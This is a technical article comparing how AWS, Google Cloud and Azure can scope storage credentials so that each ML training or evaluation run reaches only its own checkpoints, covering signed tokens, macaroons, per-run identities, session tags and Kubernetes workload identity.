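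In *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues*, ellievail (2026) reported that user delegation, already available for blobs, had become generally available for those three services too. Teams that keep some checkpoints on Azure Files therefore no longer need the account key to issue narrow tokens there.

In February Microsoft previewed a feature that lets the issuer of a signature name the identity that may use it. The user must then log in as that identity (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). A thief who finds the signature in a log file can't use it without that login. Hostile code inside the job probably can use it, because it can log in the same way the job does.

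Microsoft's *Faster, Secure Reads for AI Workloads* introduced a preview of session-based authentication in November. A job logs in once and receives a credential that can read objects from one container for five minutes. This is mainly meant to speed up reads, because Azure checks the job's permissions when the session starts instead of at every read. Microsoft lists AI training among the uses. Azure ties the session to the network context of the client that created it, which makes a stolen credential hard to use elsewhere.

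These sessions don't narrow access to a checkpoint, though, since the job can still read anything in the container that its identity can read. The job also has to keep its Entra login, because the preview supports only reads and all other operations need the login. The tampered package could open a new session every five minutes, or one for another container if the identity has access to it.

Microsoft recommends that programs use Entra ID with managed identities (identities whose secrets Azure manages) whenever possible, and user delegation signatures where a shared access signature (SAS) is necessary. For checkpoints, that advice works only if the jobs have separate identities. If they share one, a signature for a single prefix gives much narrower access than the identity does.

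### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With all three providers, a job that holds a narrow token must ask an issuer for a narrower one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens, called macaroons, that any holder can weaken by adding conditions, or caveats, and then pass on without contacting the issuer.

Macaroons use the same kind of code as Azure's signatures, but in a chain. The storage service starts with a secret key *K* and a random identifier, and computes a signature *s*₀. Each later signature uses the previous one as its key:

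*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "object is under checkpoints/run-041/")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation is read")

A macaroon contains the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest signature. A launcher that has a macaroon with signature *s*₁ can add the caveat "operation is read", compute *s*₂ and give the new macaroon to a job. The job can't remove that caveat, because doing so would require *s*₁, which can't feasibly be computed from *s*₂. When the job makes a request, the storage service recomputes the chain from *K* and checks that every caveat holds.

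The holder of an Azure signature can't add a restriction to it because Azure computes one HMAC over all the parameters. Adding a restriction changes the message, and only someone with the signing key can compute the new HMAC.

In a large evaluation, a launcher with access to 50 checkpoints could start 50 processes and give each one a token for a single checkpoint, without calling a broker or being limited by a request quota. It would still have to keep its own macaroon away from those processes.

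Macaroons can also require proof from another service. For example, the issuer might add a caveat requiring each request to include a recent approval from the company's access system. An administrator could then cut off one job by telling that system to stop approving it, without interrupting the others. Birgisson and colleagues describe this kind of freshness check as one of four ways to revoke access. The others are very short lifetimes, revocation lists or similar outside records, and splitting authority over several credentials.

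However, only the service holding *K* can verify a macaroon, so a customer can't add macaroons to S3 or Azure on its own. It could put its own macaroon-checking proxy in front of the bucket, but then every 980 GB checkpoint would have to pass through it. It would be more practical for the broker to exchange macaroons for ordinary provider tokens, though this brings back the call to the broker. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons have no real advantage over older public-key schemes except efficiency and ease of adoption. Ten years later, Madden (2024) still listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

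The holder of a token from any of the three providers cannot narrow it alone. Google allows one boundary per token, and changing an Azure signature makes it invalid. The holder of an AWS session can request another session with a stricter policy if the trust rules permit it, but AWS issues a separate credential that doesn't inherit the old session's restrictions. Google's local token material and Azure's user delegation key come closest, since both can produce many narrow tokens without further calls to the provider. They belong in the broker, because a job that held either one could give itself any access the broker has.

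The table compares the three mechanisms, using the user delegation type for Azure.

| | AWS session policy | Google boundary | Azure user delegation SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest scope | One action on one object | One object, with permissions capped by role | One object, or one saved version of it |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes to 12 hours; at most one hour with role chaining | One hour in Google's example | Up to seven days |
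| Early revocation | Deny the session by name | Remove the service account's role, which affects all its tokens | Revoke the delegation keys or remove the signer's role, which affects other signatures too |
| Size limit | 2,048 characters, plus a limit on the compressed token | Ten rules and one boundary per token | One container, prefix or object per signature |

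## Standing grants on prefixes and buckets

A company can store a standing rule with the data, such as one that lets the role `run-041` read and write under `checkpoints/run-041/`, instead of writing a broker that decides which prefixes each job may open. The cloud provider applies the rule until somebody deletes it. Under these rules, two jobs with the same identity get the same access, so most of the examples below assume that each training run has its own role or service account, named after the run.

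### S3 Access Grants

S3 Access Grants is an AWS service that stores such rules and issues temporary credentials based on them. According to AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts*, an administrator first creates an instance, which holds the rules, and then registers a location, which links part of the storage to a role that can open it. AWS recommends registering `s3://`, which covers every bucket in the account and region. The administrator can then add grants, each of which gives one identity read access, write access or both to a bucket, prefix or object within a location. The identity can be a role, or a person or group in the company's staff directory.

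This command creates the grant for run-041:

```
aws s3control create-access-grant \
  --account-id 111122223333 \
  --access-grants-location-id default \
  --access-grants-location-configuration \
      S3SubPrefix="example-models/checkpoints/run-041/*" \
  --permission READWRITE \
  --grantee GranteeType=IAM,GranteeIdentifier=arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/run-041
```

AWS's *Create grants* notes that a grant can cover a prefix that doesn't exist yet, so a launcher can create the grant before the run saves its first checkpoint. The bucket must already exist.

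When the job needs its checkpoints, it calls GetDataAccess with a path and a permission level. AWS looks for a matching grant, assumes the location's role and returns a temporary credential that works only within the grant's scope. AWS acts as the broker here, making the same AssumeRole call that a company's own broker would make.

AWS's *Scaling data access with Amazon S3 Access Grants* describes a set-up in which the job's role needs only the `s3:GetDataAccess` permission, and only the Access Grants service can assume the location's role. The tampered benchmark package therefore can't get the parent credential. But grants don't remove existing permissions, so if the job's role can still read the whole bucket under an old one, the package can skip `GetDataAccess` and read everything.

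The location's role deserves care because it sets the upper limit on every credential's permissions. AWS's sample policy for the role includes `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, which allows old versions to be permanently deleted. Without that permission, holders of write grants could not use them to erase a checkpoint's earlier versions. A run with write access could still replace its current checkpoints, because grants have no separate level for only creating new objects.

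The flagship model can have its own location and role, with an explicit deny that keeps the general role out of the flagship's prefix. An administrator who then grants someone `example-models/*` through the general location won't accidentally expose the flagship. AWS also suggests using the location's role to refuse requests from outside the company's private network, so that a copied credential doesn't work outside it.

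Credentials from GetDataAccess last one hour by default and up to 12 hours on request. A 30-day training run could need as few as 60 of them, compared with 720 from a broker whose credentials are limited to one hour by role chaining. However, the job chooses the duration, so hostile code in the job can request the full 12 hours. Setting a one-hour maximum on the location's role should prevent that.

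AWS's instructions for creating a grant don't mention setting an expiry date. A person or script has to delete the grant when the run ends, and credentials AWS has already issued under it keep working until they expire.

### Default and Minimal credentials

A job that asks for one checkpoint can receive a credential for the whole run. AWS's *Request access to Amazon S3 data through S3 Access Grants* describes a `privilege` parameter that controls this scope. With `Default`, the credential covers everything in the matching grant, while `Minimal` limits it to the path in the request.

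Suppose run-041 has saved 20 checkpoints of 65 objects each, and the evaluation job's role has a read grant on `checkpoints/run-041/*`. The job needs the weights from step 12000. The table omits the prefix that all the paths share.

| Path requested | Setting | What the credential can read | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `step-12000/weights/*` | Default | All of run-041 | 1,300 |
| `step-12000/weights/*` | Minimal | The weight shards of step 12000 | 16 |
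| `step-12000/*` | Minimal | The whole checkpoint, with optimizer state | 65 |
| `step-12000/` | Minimal | Only an object with exactly that name | 0 |

The last request grants no useful access because it lacks an asterisk. The job also needs the manifest, which is outside `weights/`. It can request a second credential for that one object, with `targetType` set to `Object`, or use the 65-object credential.

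AWS made the wider setting the default because most programs read many objects under the same prefix and can reuse one credential for all of them. `Minimal` is worth the trouble if credentials might be written to a log file, since a thief would get access to 16 objects instead of 1,300. It doesn't limit what the tampered package can access, because the package can call GetDataAccess again and ask for `Default`.

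Hostile code can use every grant that matches the job's identity. To limit the evaluation job to one checkpoint, the administrator has to write a grant for that checkpoint alone and make sure the identity has no broader grant. When several grants match a request, AWS uses the one whose location is closest to the requested path, according to AWS's *GetDataAccess*. If the identity had both grants, a request for `checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/*` would get the narrow one, but hostile code could request `checkpoints/*` and get the broad one.

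The same call has an optional field, `auditContext`, in which a program can name the job the credential is for. AWS copies the text into its CloudTrail access log, where it helps an investigator connect a request to a job. But because the caller writes the text, a hostile caller could enter another job's name.

### Training jobs that use a person's grants

Companies that train on SageMaker AI, AWS's managed machine-learning service, can attach grants to people instead of creating a role for each run. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation* (2025) announced the feature that makes this possible, which passes the identity of the person who launches a job through to the storage request. SageMaker calls Access Grants on that person's behalf and uses the credential it receives to access the data.

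If the call fails, SageMaker falls back to the execution role that the platform team assigned to the job. AWS's *Connect Studio JupyterLab notebooks to Amazon S3 Access Grants* therefore tells administrators to remove the related S3 permissions from that role if they want grants to control all access. If a team skips this step, an engineer without a grant for the flagship model can launch a job that reads the model through the execution role.

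Grants to the execution role also affect access. Since March 2025, S3 Access Grants has evaluated a person's directory permissions together with those of the role in use, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Access Grants simplify authentication* (2025). A grant on `checkpoints/*` to a shared execution role could let every user's jobs access every run's checkpoints, regardless of the users' personal grants.

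Personal grants don't protect one user's runs from each other. If an engineer launches run-041 and run-052 and has write grants for both, AWS matches the same person in each case, so the grants would not stop a compromised run-041 from reading or overwriting run-052's checkpoints. A senior researcher's quick benchmark job can likewise open every model the researcher can, which may include the flagship. Personal grants do separate different people's runs, which is an improvement over one role for everybody.

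By default, a job can continue under the user's identity for seven days after launch, according to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation with Amazon SageMaker Studio*. For a 30-day run, an administrator has to raise this limit, which can be set as high as 90 days. Jobs that use trusted identity propagation can't use SageMaker's Debugger, Profiler or Remote Debug, and they can't combine Access Grants with Pipe mode, one of the ways SageMaker feeds S3 data to a job.

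### Access points

An S3 access point is a named entrance to a bucket, with its own policy. A company can create one for each run and leave the bucket itself as it is. This policy lets the role `run-041` read and write its own checkpoints through an access point of the same name:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/run-041"},
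    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:us-east-1:111122223333:accesspoint/run-041/object/checkpoints/run-041/*"
  }]
}
```

An access point's policy has no effect until the bucket also allows the access. AWS's *Configuring IAM policies for using access points* recommends a bucket policy that accepts any request arriving through an access point in the owner's account. Nobody then has to edit the bucket policy for each new run. But anyone who can create access points and write their policies can grant access to the checkpoints, so few people should have those permissions.

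The restrictions apply only to requests made through the access point, so a role that can also access the bucket directly can bypass them, as with Access Grants. AWS offers a sample bucket policy that blocks reads, writes and deletions unless they come through an access point tied to a private network. The policy doesn't block `s3:ListBucket`, so a role with direct listing permission could still see the names of all 400 checkpoints. AWS also warns that some features, such as replication between regions, don't work through access points.

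A job that lists its checkpoints needs another statement with a condition on `s3:prefix`, like the one in the session policy for the evaluation job. AWS's listing example leaves out that condition, so the user can list everything in the bucket.

Each job has to know which access point to use. AWS says this takes extra logic and that access points work best when access patterns seldom change. They suit a few long-lived models better than a hyperparameter search (many short runs that try different training settings), which would require creating and deleting hundreds of access points a day.

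### Managed folders and conditional bindings on Google Cloud

Google Cloud lets an administrator turn a prefix into a managed folder and grant roles on it. The rule that lets run-041 read its own checkpoints would be:

```
managed folder:  checkpoints/run-041/
role:            roles/storage.objectViewer
identity:        serviceAccount:run-041@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com
```

The role applies to every object whose name starts with the folder's path. Google Cloud requires that path to end with a slash, so it can't match run-0410 by mistake. To save new checkpoints, the run also needs the Storage Object Creator role on the folder. The administrator can create a managed folder over objects that already exist, so the company doesn't have to move its old checkpoints. The bucket must have uniform bucket-level access switched on, a setting that disables separate access lists on individual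 objects.

Permissions on nested folders are cumulative. A service account with read access to `checkpoints/` can read every run below it, and no rule on `checkpoints/flagship/` can take that access away, because Google's deny policies can't be set on buckets or managed folders. The only remedy is to replace the broad grant with narrower ones.

The other method is a conditional role binding, an entry in the bucket's own policy that gives an identity a role only when a test is true. For run-041 the test would be:

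```
resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/example-models/objects/checkpoints/run-041/')
```

This is the expression from the Credential Access Boundary with a shorter path, and it too covers reads but not list requests. Conditional bindings are also much harder to scale, because each bucket keeps all of its bindings in one policy. That policy can hold at most 1,500 entries for identities, and Google Cloud counts an identity each time it appears. If every run needs one role for reading and another for writing, a bucket can serve no more than 750 runs, and Google may allow fewer when bindings have conditions.

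The limit is tighter for jobs that share a service account, because one policy can contain only 20 bindings with the same role and identity but different conditions. Each condition can have up to 12 logical operators, enough to join 13 prefix tests with "or", so a shared account can have a given role on at most 260 separate prefixes.

Trying out conditions can also have a lasting effect. Google Cloud warns that its transfer service can't copy managed folders into a project's buckets if any bucket in that project has ever had a condition that uses the bucket or object resource type. Managed folders are the better choice for a new checkpoint store.

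### One bucket per run or project

A company can avoid prefix rules by giving each run or project its own bucket. Permission to list one bucket then reveals nothing about runs in the others, and a missing slash in a prefix can't expose their weights.

On S3, the company doesn't have to name each bucket in a policy. General purpose buckets have supported access control by tag since November 2025, as AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control* (2025) announced. An administrator enables the feature on a bucket, adds a tag such as `project=reasoning`, and attaches this statement to the project's role:

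```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/project": "reasoning"}
  }
}
```

The role can now use every bucket with that tag, including buckets the team creates later. This saves policy edits, but anyone who can change a bucket's tags can also change who reads it. Tags added for cost reports can become access rules, so AWS's *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* advises reviewing existing tags before enabling the feature. Enabling it also blocks the older PutBucketTagging call, so scripts that use that call will fail until updated.

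A bucket tag can't separate two prefixes in one bucket. When a job requests an object, AWS checks the tag on the bucket, and a prefix has no tags of its own. If run-041 and run-052 share a bucket, the role can therefore read both runs or neither. The administrator could separate the runs by adding a path to the statement's `Resource` line, but every run would then need its own line again.

Tags on objects or access points can make finer distinctions. A policy can test the tags of individual objects, but the company would have to tag all 26,000 objects correctly and prevent jobs from changing the tags. A policy can also test an access point's tag, regardless of the bucket's, using the `s3:AccessPointTag` condition described in AWS's *Using tags with S3 Access Points for general purpose buckets*. One policy can then cover many access points, though somebody still has to write the path that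 confines each one to its run.

Giving each run its own bucket creates extra work. An evaluation that compares 50 runs has to find and open 50 buckets. On Google Cloud, a project can create only about one bucket every two seconds, so creating buckets for a 1,000-run search would take about 33 minutes. Google Cloud's *Quotas & limits* recommends using fewer buckets with more objects in most cases, and creating buckets in advance for services that have to stay available. One bucket per project, with prefix rules for the runs inside it, is usually a sensible compromise, though the flagship model can have its own bucket.

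### Quotas and the number of runs

A plain S3 bucket policy reaches its size limit first. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3) Service Limits*, a third-party list of quotas, gives the maximum policy size as 20 KB. With white space removed, a statement that lets one role read and write one run's prefix takes about 184 characters, so a policy can cover roughly 110 runs, or fewer if each also needs a listing rule.

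AWS will raise several of the other quotas on request. AWS's *S3 Access Grants limitations* gives a default of 100,000 grants, and its *Access points naming rules, restrictions, and limitations* gives a default of 10,000 access points. The default for buckets is also 10,000, which AWS can increase to one million (AWS, 2024). Once an account's bucket quota has been raised, AWS rejects unpaged requests to list its buckets, so programs must request the list in pages.

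| Mechanism | Current quota | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Access Grants | 100,000 grants and 1,000 locations per instance; one instance per account and region | Yes |
| S3 access points | 10,000 per account and region; 20 KB of policy each | Yes, the number of access points |
| S3 buckets | 10,000 per account | Yes, up to one million |
| S3 bucket policy | 20 KB per bucket | No |
| Google managed folders | No maximum per bucket; 1,500 identities per folder; 15 levels of nesting | No |
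| Google conditional bindings | 1,500 identity entries per policy; 20 bindings for the same role and identity | No |
| Google buckets | About one creation or deletion every two seconds per project | No |

On AWS, access points work for a few hundred long-lived runs. Project buckets with tags also work at that scale if runs within a project are allowed to access each other's checkpoints. AWS recommends ordinary policies for small cases and suggests Access Grants once those policies get too long. On Google Cloud, conditional bindings can also support a few hundred runs, but managed folders do the same job without requiring every launch to edit a shared policy.

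For tens of thousands of runs, the realistic choices are Access Grants on AWS and managed folders on Google Cloud. If each run needs one grant for its checkpoints and another for its results, the default Access Grants quota covers 50,000 runs. A million buckets would be enough in number, but each one needs its own settings and tags and must eventually be deleted.

A team may have trouble maintaining its grants well before it reaches these limits, and the providers' quota pages give no figures for that. At 200 new runs a day, a launcher that creates two grants per run and never deletes any would reach the default quota in 250 days. Most of those grants would belong to finished runs, and any role that still existed could keep using them.

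## Giving each training run its own identity

A grant on a prefix separates run-041 from run-052 only if the two runs have different identities. A platform team can create a role or service account for each run, or keep one role for all runs and label each temporary session with the run's name. Separate roles are easier to understand, but somebody has to create and delete them. Using labels requires the team to control who can set them.

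### A role or service account for every run

In the first design, a launcher creates a role called `run-041`, gives it access to `checkpoints/run-041/` and starts the job under it. An administrator can then audit or revoke that run's access separately from the others.

An AWS account can hold 1,000 roles by default. AWS automatically approves increases up to a maximum, which AWS (2026) raised from 5,000 to 10,000 in May. At 200 new runs a day, a launcher that never deletes roles would reach the default limit in five days and the maximum in 50. If it deletes each role promptly after the run ends and the average run lasts a week, about 1,400 run roles exist at a time, so one quota increase is enough. On Google Cloud, the service account quota varies by project, so the team has to look up its own in the console.

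New identities don't always work immediately. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* recommends creating roles in a separate set-up step and checking that the change has spread before production work depends on it. Google Cloud's *Create service accounts* says a new account may take 60 seconds or more to become usable. Red Hat's *GCP fails to assign permissions to installer created SA* reports that the installer for OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes product, failed when it tried to add permissions to a Google service account that wasn't yet available.

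Granting the new account a role adds a further delay. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes two minutes to take effect, but can take seven minutes or longer. This hardly matters for a 30-day training run, but a short evaluation might wait longer for its identity than it takes to run. A launcher can avoid the wait by creating identities in advance.

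The same delay applies when an administrator revokes access. Changes to Google groups can take hours to take effect, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one, so groups are a poor way to control which runs can open the flagship model.

Deleting an identity can take several steps. AWS's clean-up commands for one of its demonstrations delete the role's inline policy first and then the role. A script that skips the first step will leave old roles behind. On Google Cloud, a new account doesn't inherit the access of a deleted account with the same name. Pulumi (2026), which makes software for managing cloud resources, warns users to reapply the roles after re-creating an account. This is inconvenient after an accidental deletion, but it stops a new `run-041` from getting access to the old one's checkpoints.

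### One role with a label for the run

AWS lets the caller of AssumeRole attach session tags, which are pairs of a key and a value such as `run=run-041`. Policies can test these tags or insert their values into an object's path. A team could attach this policy to one role and use it for every run:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
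      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "s3:prefix": "checkpoints/${aws:PrincipalTag/run}/*"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/checkpoints/${aws:PrincipalTag/run}/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

When a session tagged `run-041` makes a request, AWS replaces the placeholder in the policy with `run-041`, so the session can read and write only under `checkpoints/run-041/`. The same policy limits a session tagged `run-052` to `checkpoints/run-052/`, so the team doesn't need to write a new policy for each run.

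If the launcher omits the tag, the job gets no access. AWS's *IAM policy elements* explains that a resource path containing a variable with no value doesn't match any resource. The job then fails, so somebody notices the mistake. A policy can specify a default value for when the tag is missing, but here that would let every untagged job into the default folder. The policy's version date also matters, because AWS treats the placeholder as ordinary text in older policy versions.

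Tag values can contain slashes, so the value `run-041/step-12000` would limit the same policy to a single checkpoint. They can't contain asterisks, so a launcher can't accidentally request access to every run by using `*` as the value.

Each tag can have only one value, so a job that compares two runs needs either a second tag and a policy statement that uses it, or a second credential. AWS allows up to 50 tags per session, though a caller may reach the limit on compressed token size first.

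An administrator can still cut off one run by adding a statement to the shared role that denies every action when the `run` tag is `run-041`. The larger risk is a bad edit to the shared role. If somebody adds read access to `checkpoints/*` to fix one urgent job, every run gets that access, whereas with separate roles only one run would.

### Who can set the label

The session's access depends entirely on the label, so anyone who can choose the label can choose which checkpoints to open. If the tampered benchmark package can assume the shared role itself, it can set `run=flagship` and read the flagship model. The role's trust policy should therefore admit only the broker:

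```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/broker"},
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:TagSession"],
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": {"aws:RequestTag/run": "run-*"}
  }
}
```

The `sts:TagSession` permission lets the broker attach tags. The condition requires a `run` tag whose value begins with `run-`, so even a faulty broker can't use this role to open `checkpoints/flagship/`. The broker could still give a job access to the wrong numbered run.

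A role can also have permanent tags, which policies can use in the same way. But a session tag overrides a role tag with the same key, so a team that gives each role a permanent `run` tag must stop jobs from passing a different value when they assume the role.

By default, session tags disappear if the session assumes another role. The caller can mark a tag as transitive, which carries it into later sessions and overrides any matching tag on the next role. This is useful if jobs must assume a second role to reach a bucket in another account.

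Companies with their own identity provider can put the tags inside the signed token that a job exchanges for AWS credentials. The job can't change the run's name in the token without invalidating the signature. Because the identity provider controls the tags, the company has to protect the provider as carefully as it would a broker.

### The tags that EKS Pod Identity adds

Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, can attach labels without a custom broker. Its Pod Identity feature uses a record called an association, which links a role to a Kubernetes service account in one namespace (a named division of a cluster). When a pod under that service account needs a credential, the process works as follows:

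1. The storage library in the pod sends a signed Kubernetes token to an agent on the same machine.
2. The agent passes the token to EKS, which reads the pod's name, namespace and service account from it.
3. EKS checks the association, assumes the role with six session tags and returns the temporary credential through the agent.

The hostile package can't change the tags because EKS takes them from the signed token and its own records. AWS notes that requests its services make to STS don't count towards the customer's quota of 600 a second, so a large cluster can start many jobs at once without exhausting that quota.

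AWS lists the six tags. The right-hand column considers how well each could identify a training run.

| Tag | Could it stand for a run? |
|---|---|
| `eks-cluster-arn` | No, unless each run has its own cluster |
| `eks-cluster-name` | No, for the same reason |
| `kubernetes-namespace` | Yes, if each run has its own namespace |
| `kubernetes-service-account` | Yes, if each run has its own service account |
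| `kubernetes-pod-name` | Only for a job with one pod whose name stays the same |
| `kubernetes-pod-uid` | No, because Kubernetes generates a new value for each pod |

The service account is usually the best choice. A large run may use hundreds of pods and replace some after hardware failures, but all of them can share one service account, such as `run-041`. The shared policy then needs `${aws:PrincipalTag/kubernetes-service-account}` in place of `${aws:PrincipalTag/run}`. If two teams might use the same name in different namespaces, the path should also include the namespace tag.

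AWS demonstrated this kind of separation in *Amazon EKS Pod Identity* when it launched the feature. Pods in two namespaces shared one role, and the policy compared their tags with those on two stored secrets. Each pod could read its own namespace's secret but not the other's. The test used AWS Secrets Manager instead of S3, but the policy relied on the same session tags. This shows that the mechanism works in a simple case, but the test didn't measure how often teams make mistakes with it.

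Operators can't add a seventh tag such as `run`. They can tag the association itself, but those tags don't propagate to other resources, according to AWS's *CreatePodIdentityAssociation*. A custom tag on the role does work, but each run would again need its own role to have a different value.

Each new service account also needs an association, and a cluster can have up to 5,000 associations, according to AWS (2025). At 200 runs a day, a launcher that never deletes them would reach that limit in 25 days. New associations can take several seconds to take effect, so the launcher should create one before it starts the pods.

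Kubernetes permissions now decide who can read the checkpoints. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can normally select any service account there. If the service accounts `run-041` and `flagship` are both in the `research` namespace, an engineer who can launch pods there can start one as `flagship`. Hostile code can do the same if its pod has permission to create other pods. The team can put sensitive runs in a separate namespace, or let only a launcher create pods and have it check which service account each user may choose.

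Permission to create associations needs the same care. AWS offers a controller that makes associations easier to automate by managing them as Kubernetes objects. But anyone who can create those objects may be able to give a service account access to storage. The shared role's trust policy can at least limit which clusters can use the role, so that a `run-041` account in a test cluster can't access the production run's folder.

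### Choosing between tags and session policies

In 2026, AWS added another way to narrow a shared role. An operator can attach a session policy to each association, and EKS applies that policy whenever it assumes the role for a pod, so the job can't leave it out. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* suggests the feature for data-processing jobs that need access to different parts of S3 and would otherwise require too many separate roles.

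The operator must turn off all six automatic tags to use the policy. AWS says that the tags and the policy together would exceed the limit on compressed token size. If the operator leaves the tags on, the request to create or update the association fails with the `PackedPolicyTooLarge` error, however short the policy is.

Tags are the better choice for ordinary training runs. Each run needs the same kind of access to a folder named after it, so one policy on the role is enough. Session policies are better for jobs that don't follow this pattern. For example, the evaluation job needs only part of one checkpoint and a place to write its results, and a session policy can list exactly those paths.

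The two methods also fail differently. A tagged job gets no access if its tag is missing. A session policy can only remove permissions, so a job that relies on one needs a role with broad access. The policy is optional, and if the launcher omits it, the job gets all of the role's permissions. EKS checks a submitted policy's format and size and tests it with a call to STS, but it can't detect that the operator entered the wrong run.

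Turning off the tags can also disable protections that depend on them. For example, if the shared role has a rule that denies access when the `kubernetes-namespace` tag equals `untrusted`, that rule no longer applies without the tag. A rule that denies access unless the tag equals `research` would instead block every job. An operator should check the role and bucket policies for such rules before switching an association to a session policy.

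Changes also take effect at different speeds. After an operator tightens a session policy, pods can receive credentials with the old permissions for up to ten seconds. A credential that a job already has keeps the old policy until it expires, which may take much longer; the log in AWS's 2023 demonstration shows a six-hour session. With tags, an administrator can edit the shared role's policy to deny one run, and the change applies to credentials already in use. If tags are turned off, the administrator first has to identify the session another way, such as by finding its name in the logs.

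Each association has its own setting, so the team can use tags for training and session policies for unusual evaluations in the same cluster. The two groups should have separate roles, because the broad role that session policies require would give tagged jobs too much access, and the role that depends on tags would give untagged jobs none.

### Direct grants on Google Kubernetes Engine

Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, can give storage access directly to a Kubernetes service account. The team doesn't need to create a matching Google Cloud service account, so it avoids that account's quota and creation delay. This grant lets run-041 read its own managed folder:

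```
managed folder:  checkpoints/run-041/
role:            roles/storage.objectViewer
identity:        principal://.../subject/ns/research/sa/run-041
```

The last line names the service account `run-041` in the namespace `research`. The dots stand for a long string that identifies the Google Cloud project. When the job requests a credential, a GKE server on the same machine gets a signed Kubernetes token for the job and exchanges it for a Google Cloud token, which lasts one hour by default. The run also needs a role that lets it write new checkpoints. Each run needs its own grants, which are policy changes and so take effect after the usual delay of about two minutes.

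Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a risk called identity sameness. If two clusters in one project both have a `run-041` account in a `research` namespace, Google Cloud treats the two accounts as the same identity. Someone who controls a test cluster could create that namespace and account and read the production run's checkpoints. Google recommends putting untrusted clusters in separate projects or keeping namespace names distinct. *About fleet Workload Identity Federation* explains that in a fleet, Google's term for a managed group of clusters, identity sameness also applies to clusters in other projects and other clouds.

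A grant can instead name the service account by its UID, which Kubernetes generates when it creates the account. This also helps if the launcher deletes `run-041` but not its grants, because a later account with the same name would get access under a name-based grant but not under a UID-based one. The launcher does have to look up the UID before creating the grant, but this is a small extra step.

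In a GKE cluster with more than 3,000 Kubernetes service accounts, the server that supplies credentials can use so much memory that Kubernetes shuts it down. By default, a project can exchange at most 6,000 tokens a minute, so if 10,000 pods each needed a new token at once, the last would wait more than a minute. Jobs should retry if their first request fails, since the credential server may need a few seconds to recognise a new pod.

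The same pattern works when another company provides the GPUs. The GPU cloud provider CoreWeave documents a set-up in which one named Kubernetes service account on its clusters can use a Google Cloud service account to read a bucket.

### When several runs share a service account

If run-041 and run-052 both use a service account called `research`, neither EKS nor GKE can give them separate access through that account. On EKS, they share an association, role and service-account tag. On GKE, every grant to the account covers both runs.

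This can happen without anybody choosing it. According to Google Cloud, Kubernetes uses the namespace's `default` service account if a pod's specification doesn't name one. A storage grant to `default` therefore covers every job in the namespace that doesn't name an account. Teams should give `default` no access to checkpoints, so that a job missing the name gets an error when it tries to use them.

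EKS still records the pod's name and UID in the session tags, so an investigator can tell the runs apart in the logs. An administrator can also deny a particular pod by its tag. But a replacement pod will have a new UID and often a new name, so this won't reliably keep a compromised run out.

Runs can reasonably share an identity if the team would be willing to lose them together. A search over 1,000 training settings might use one service account and one folder, both named `sweep-17`. The runs all use the same code and data, so an attacker who compromises one can probably compromise the rest. The team manages one identity instead of 1,000, and the search still has no access to the flagship model.

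### The machine's own credential

Each node (machine) in a cluster has its own cloud identity. A job that can get the node's credential can use it to bypass the narrower limits on its own credential. This is a particular risk when a company moves away from a shared role, because the old role may still be attached to the nodes.

On AWS, machines can by default reach the metadata address that supplies this credential, and Pod Identity doesn't block this access. AWS warns that unless the operator restricts access to the address, a pod can get the node's role and may be able to get credentials belonging to other pods on the same node.

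Operators can require IMDSv2, a newer version of the metadata service, but *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*, from the monitoring and security company Datadog, explains that they also need to set the response's hop limit to 1. A reply to an ordinary pod has to make one more network hop than a reply to the machine, so with this limit it never reaches the pod. Datadog suggests a Kubernetes network rule as a second barrier.

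GKE blocks the node's metadata service when GKE's own credential server is running on the node. However, turning on the feature for an existing cluster doesn't change the groups of nodes already in it, so jobs on those nodes can still use the node's service account until the operator updates or replaces the groups. An older GKE feature called metadata concealment doesn't restrict access to the node's service account, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata*.

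Neither block covers pods that use host networking, which puts them on the machine's own network. Some distributed training set-ups use it to speed up communication between GPUs, so the largest runs may be the ones that can get the node's credential. The safest approach is to remove all checkpoint permissions from the node's identity, which protects the bucket even if a job obtains that credential.

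Pods on the same node also share an operating-system kernel, and AWS warns that containers are not a security boundary. An attacker who breaks out of one container may be able to steal another run's credential directly from the node. A team that gives the flagship run its own identity should therefore give it its own nodes too.

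## A worked example: scoping one fine-tuning run

Even when each run has its own identity, somebody still has to decide what that identity may open. This section follows ft-041, an invented fine-tuning run on AWS, from submission to evaluation. The example can show whether the rules fit together and how much access each design leaves, but it isn't evidence of what real companies do or how often they make mistakes.

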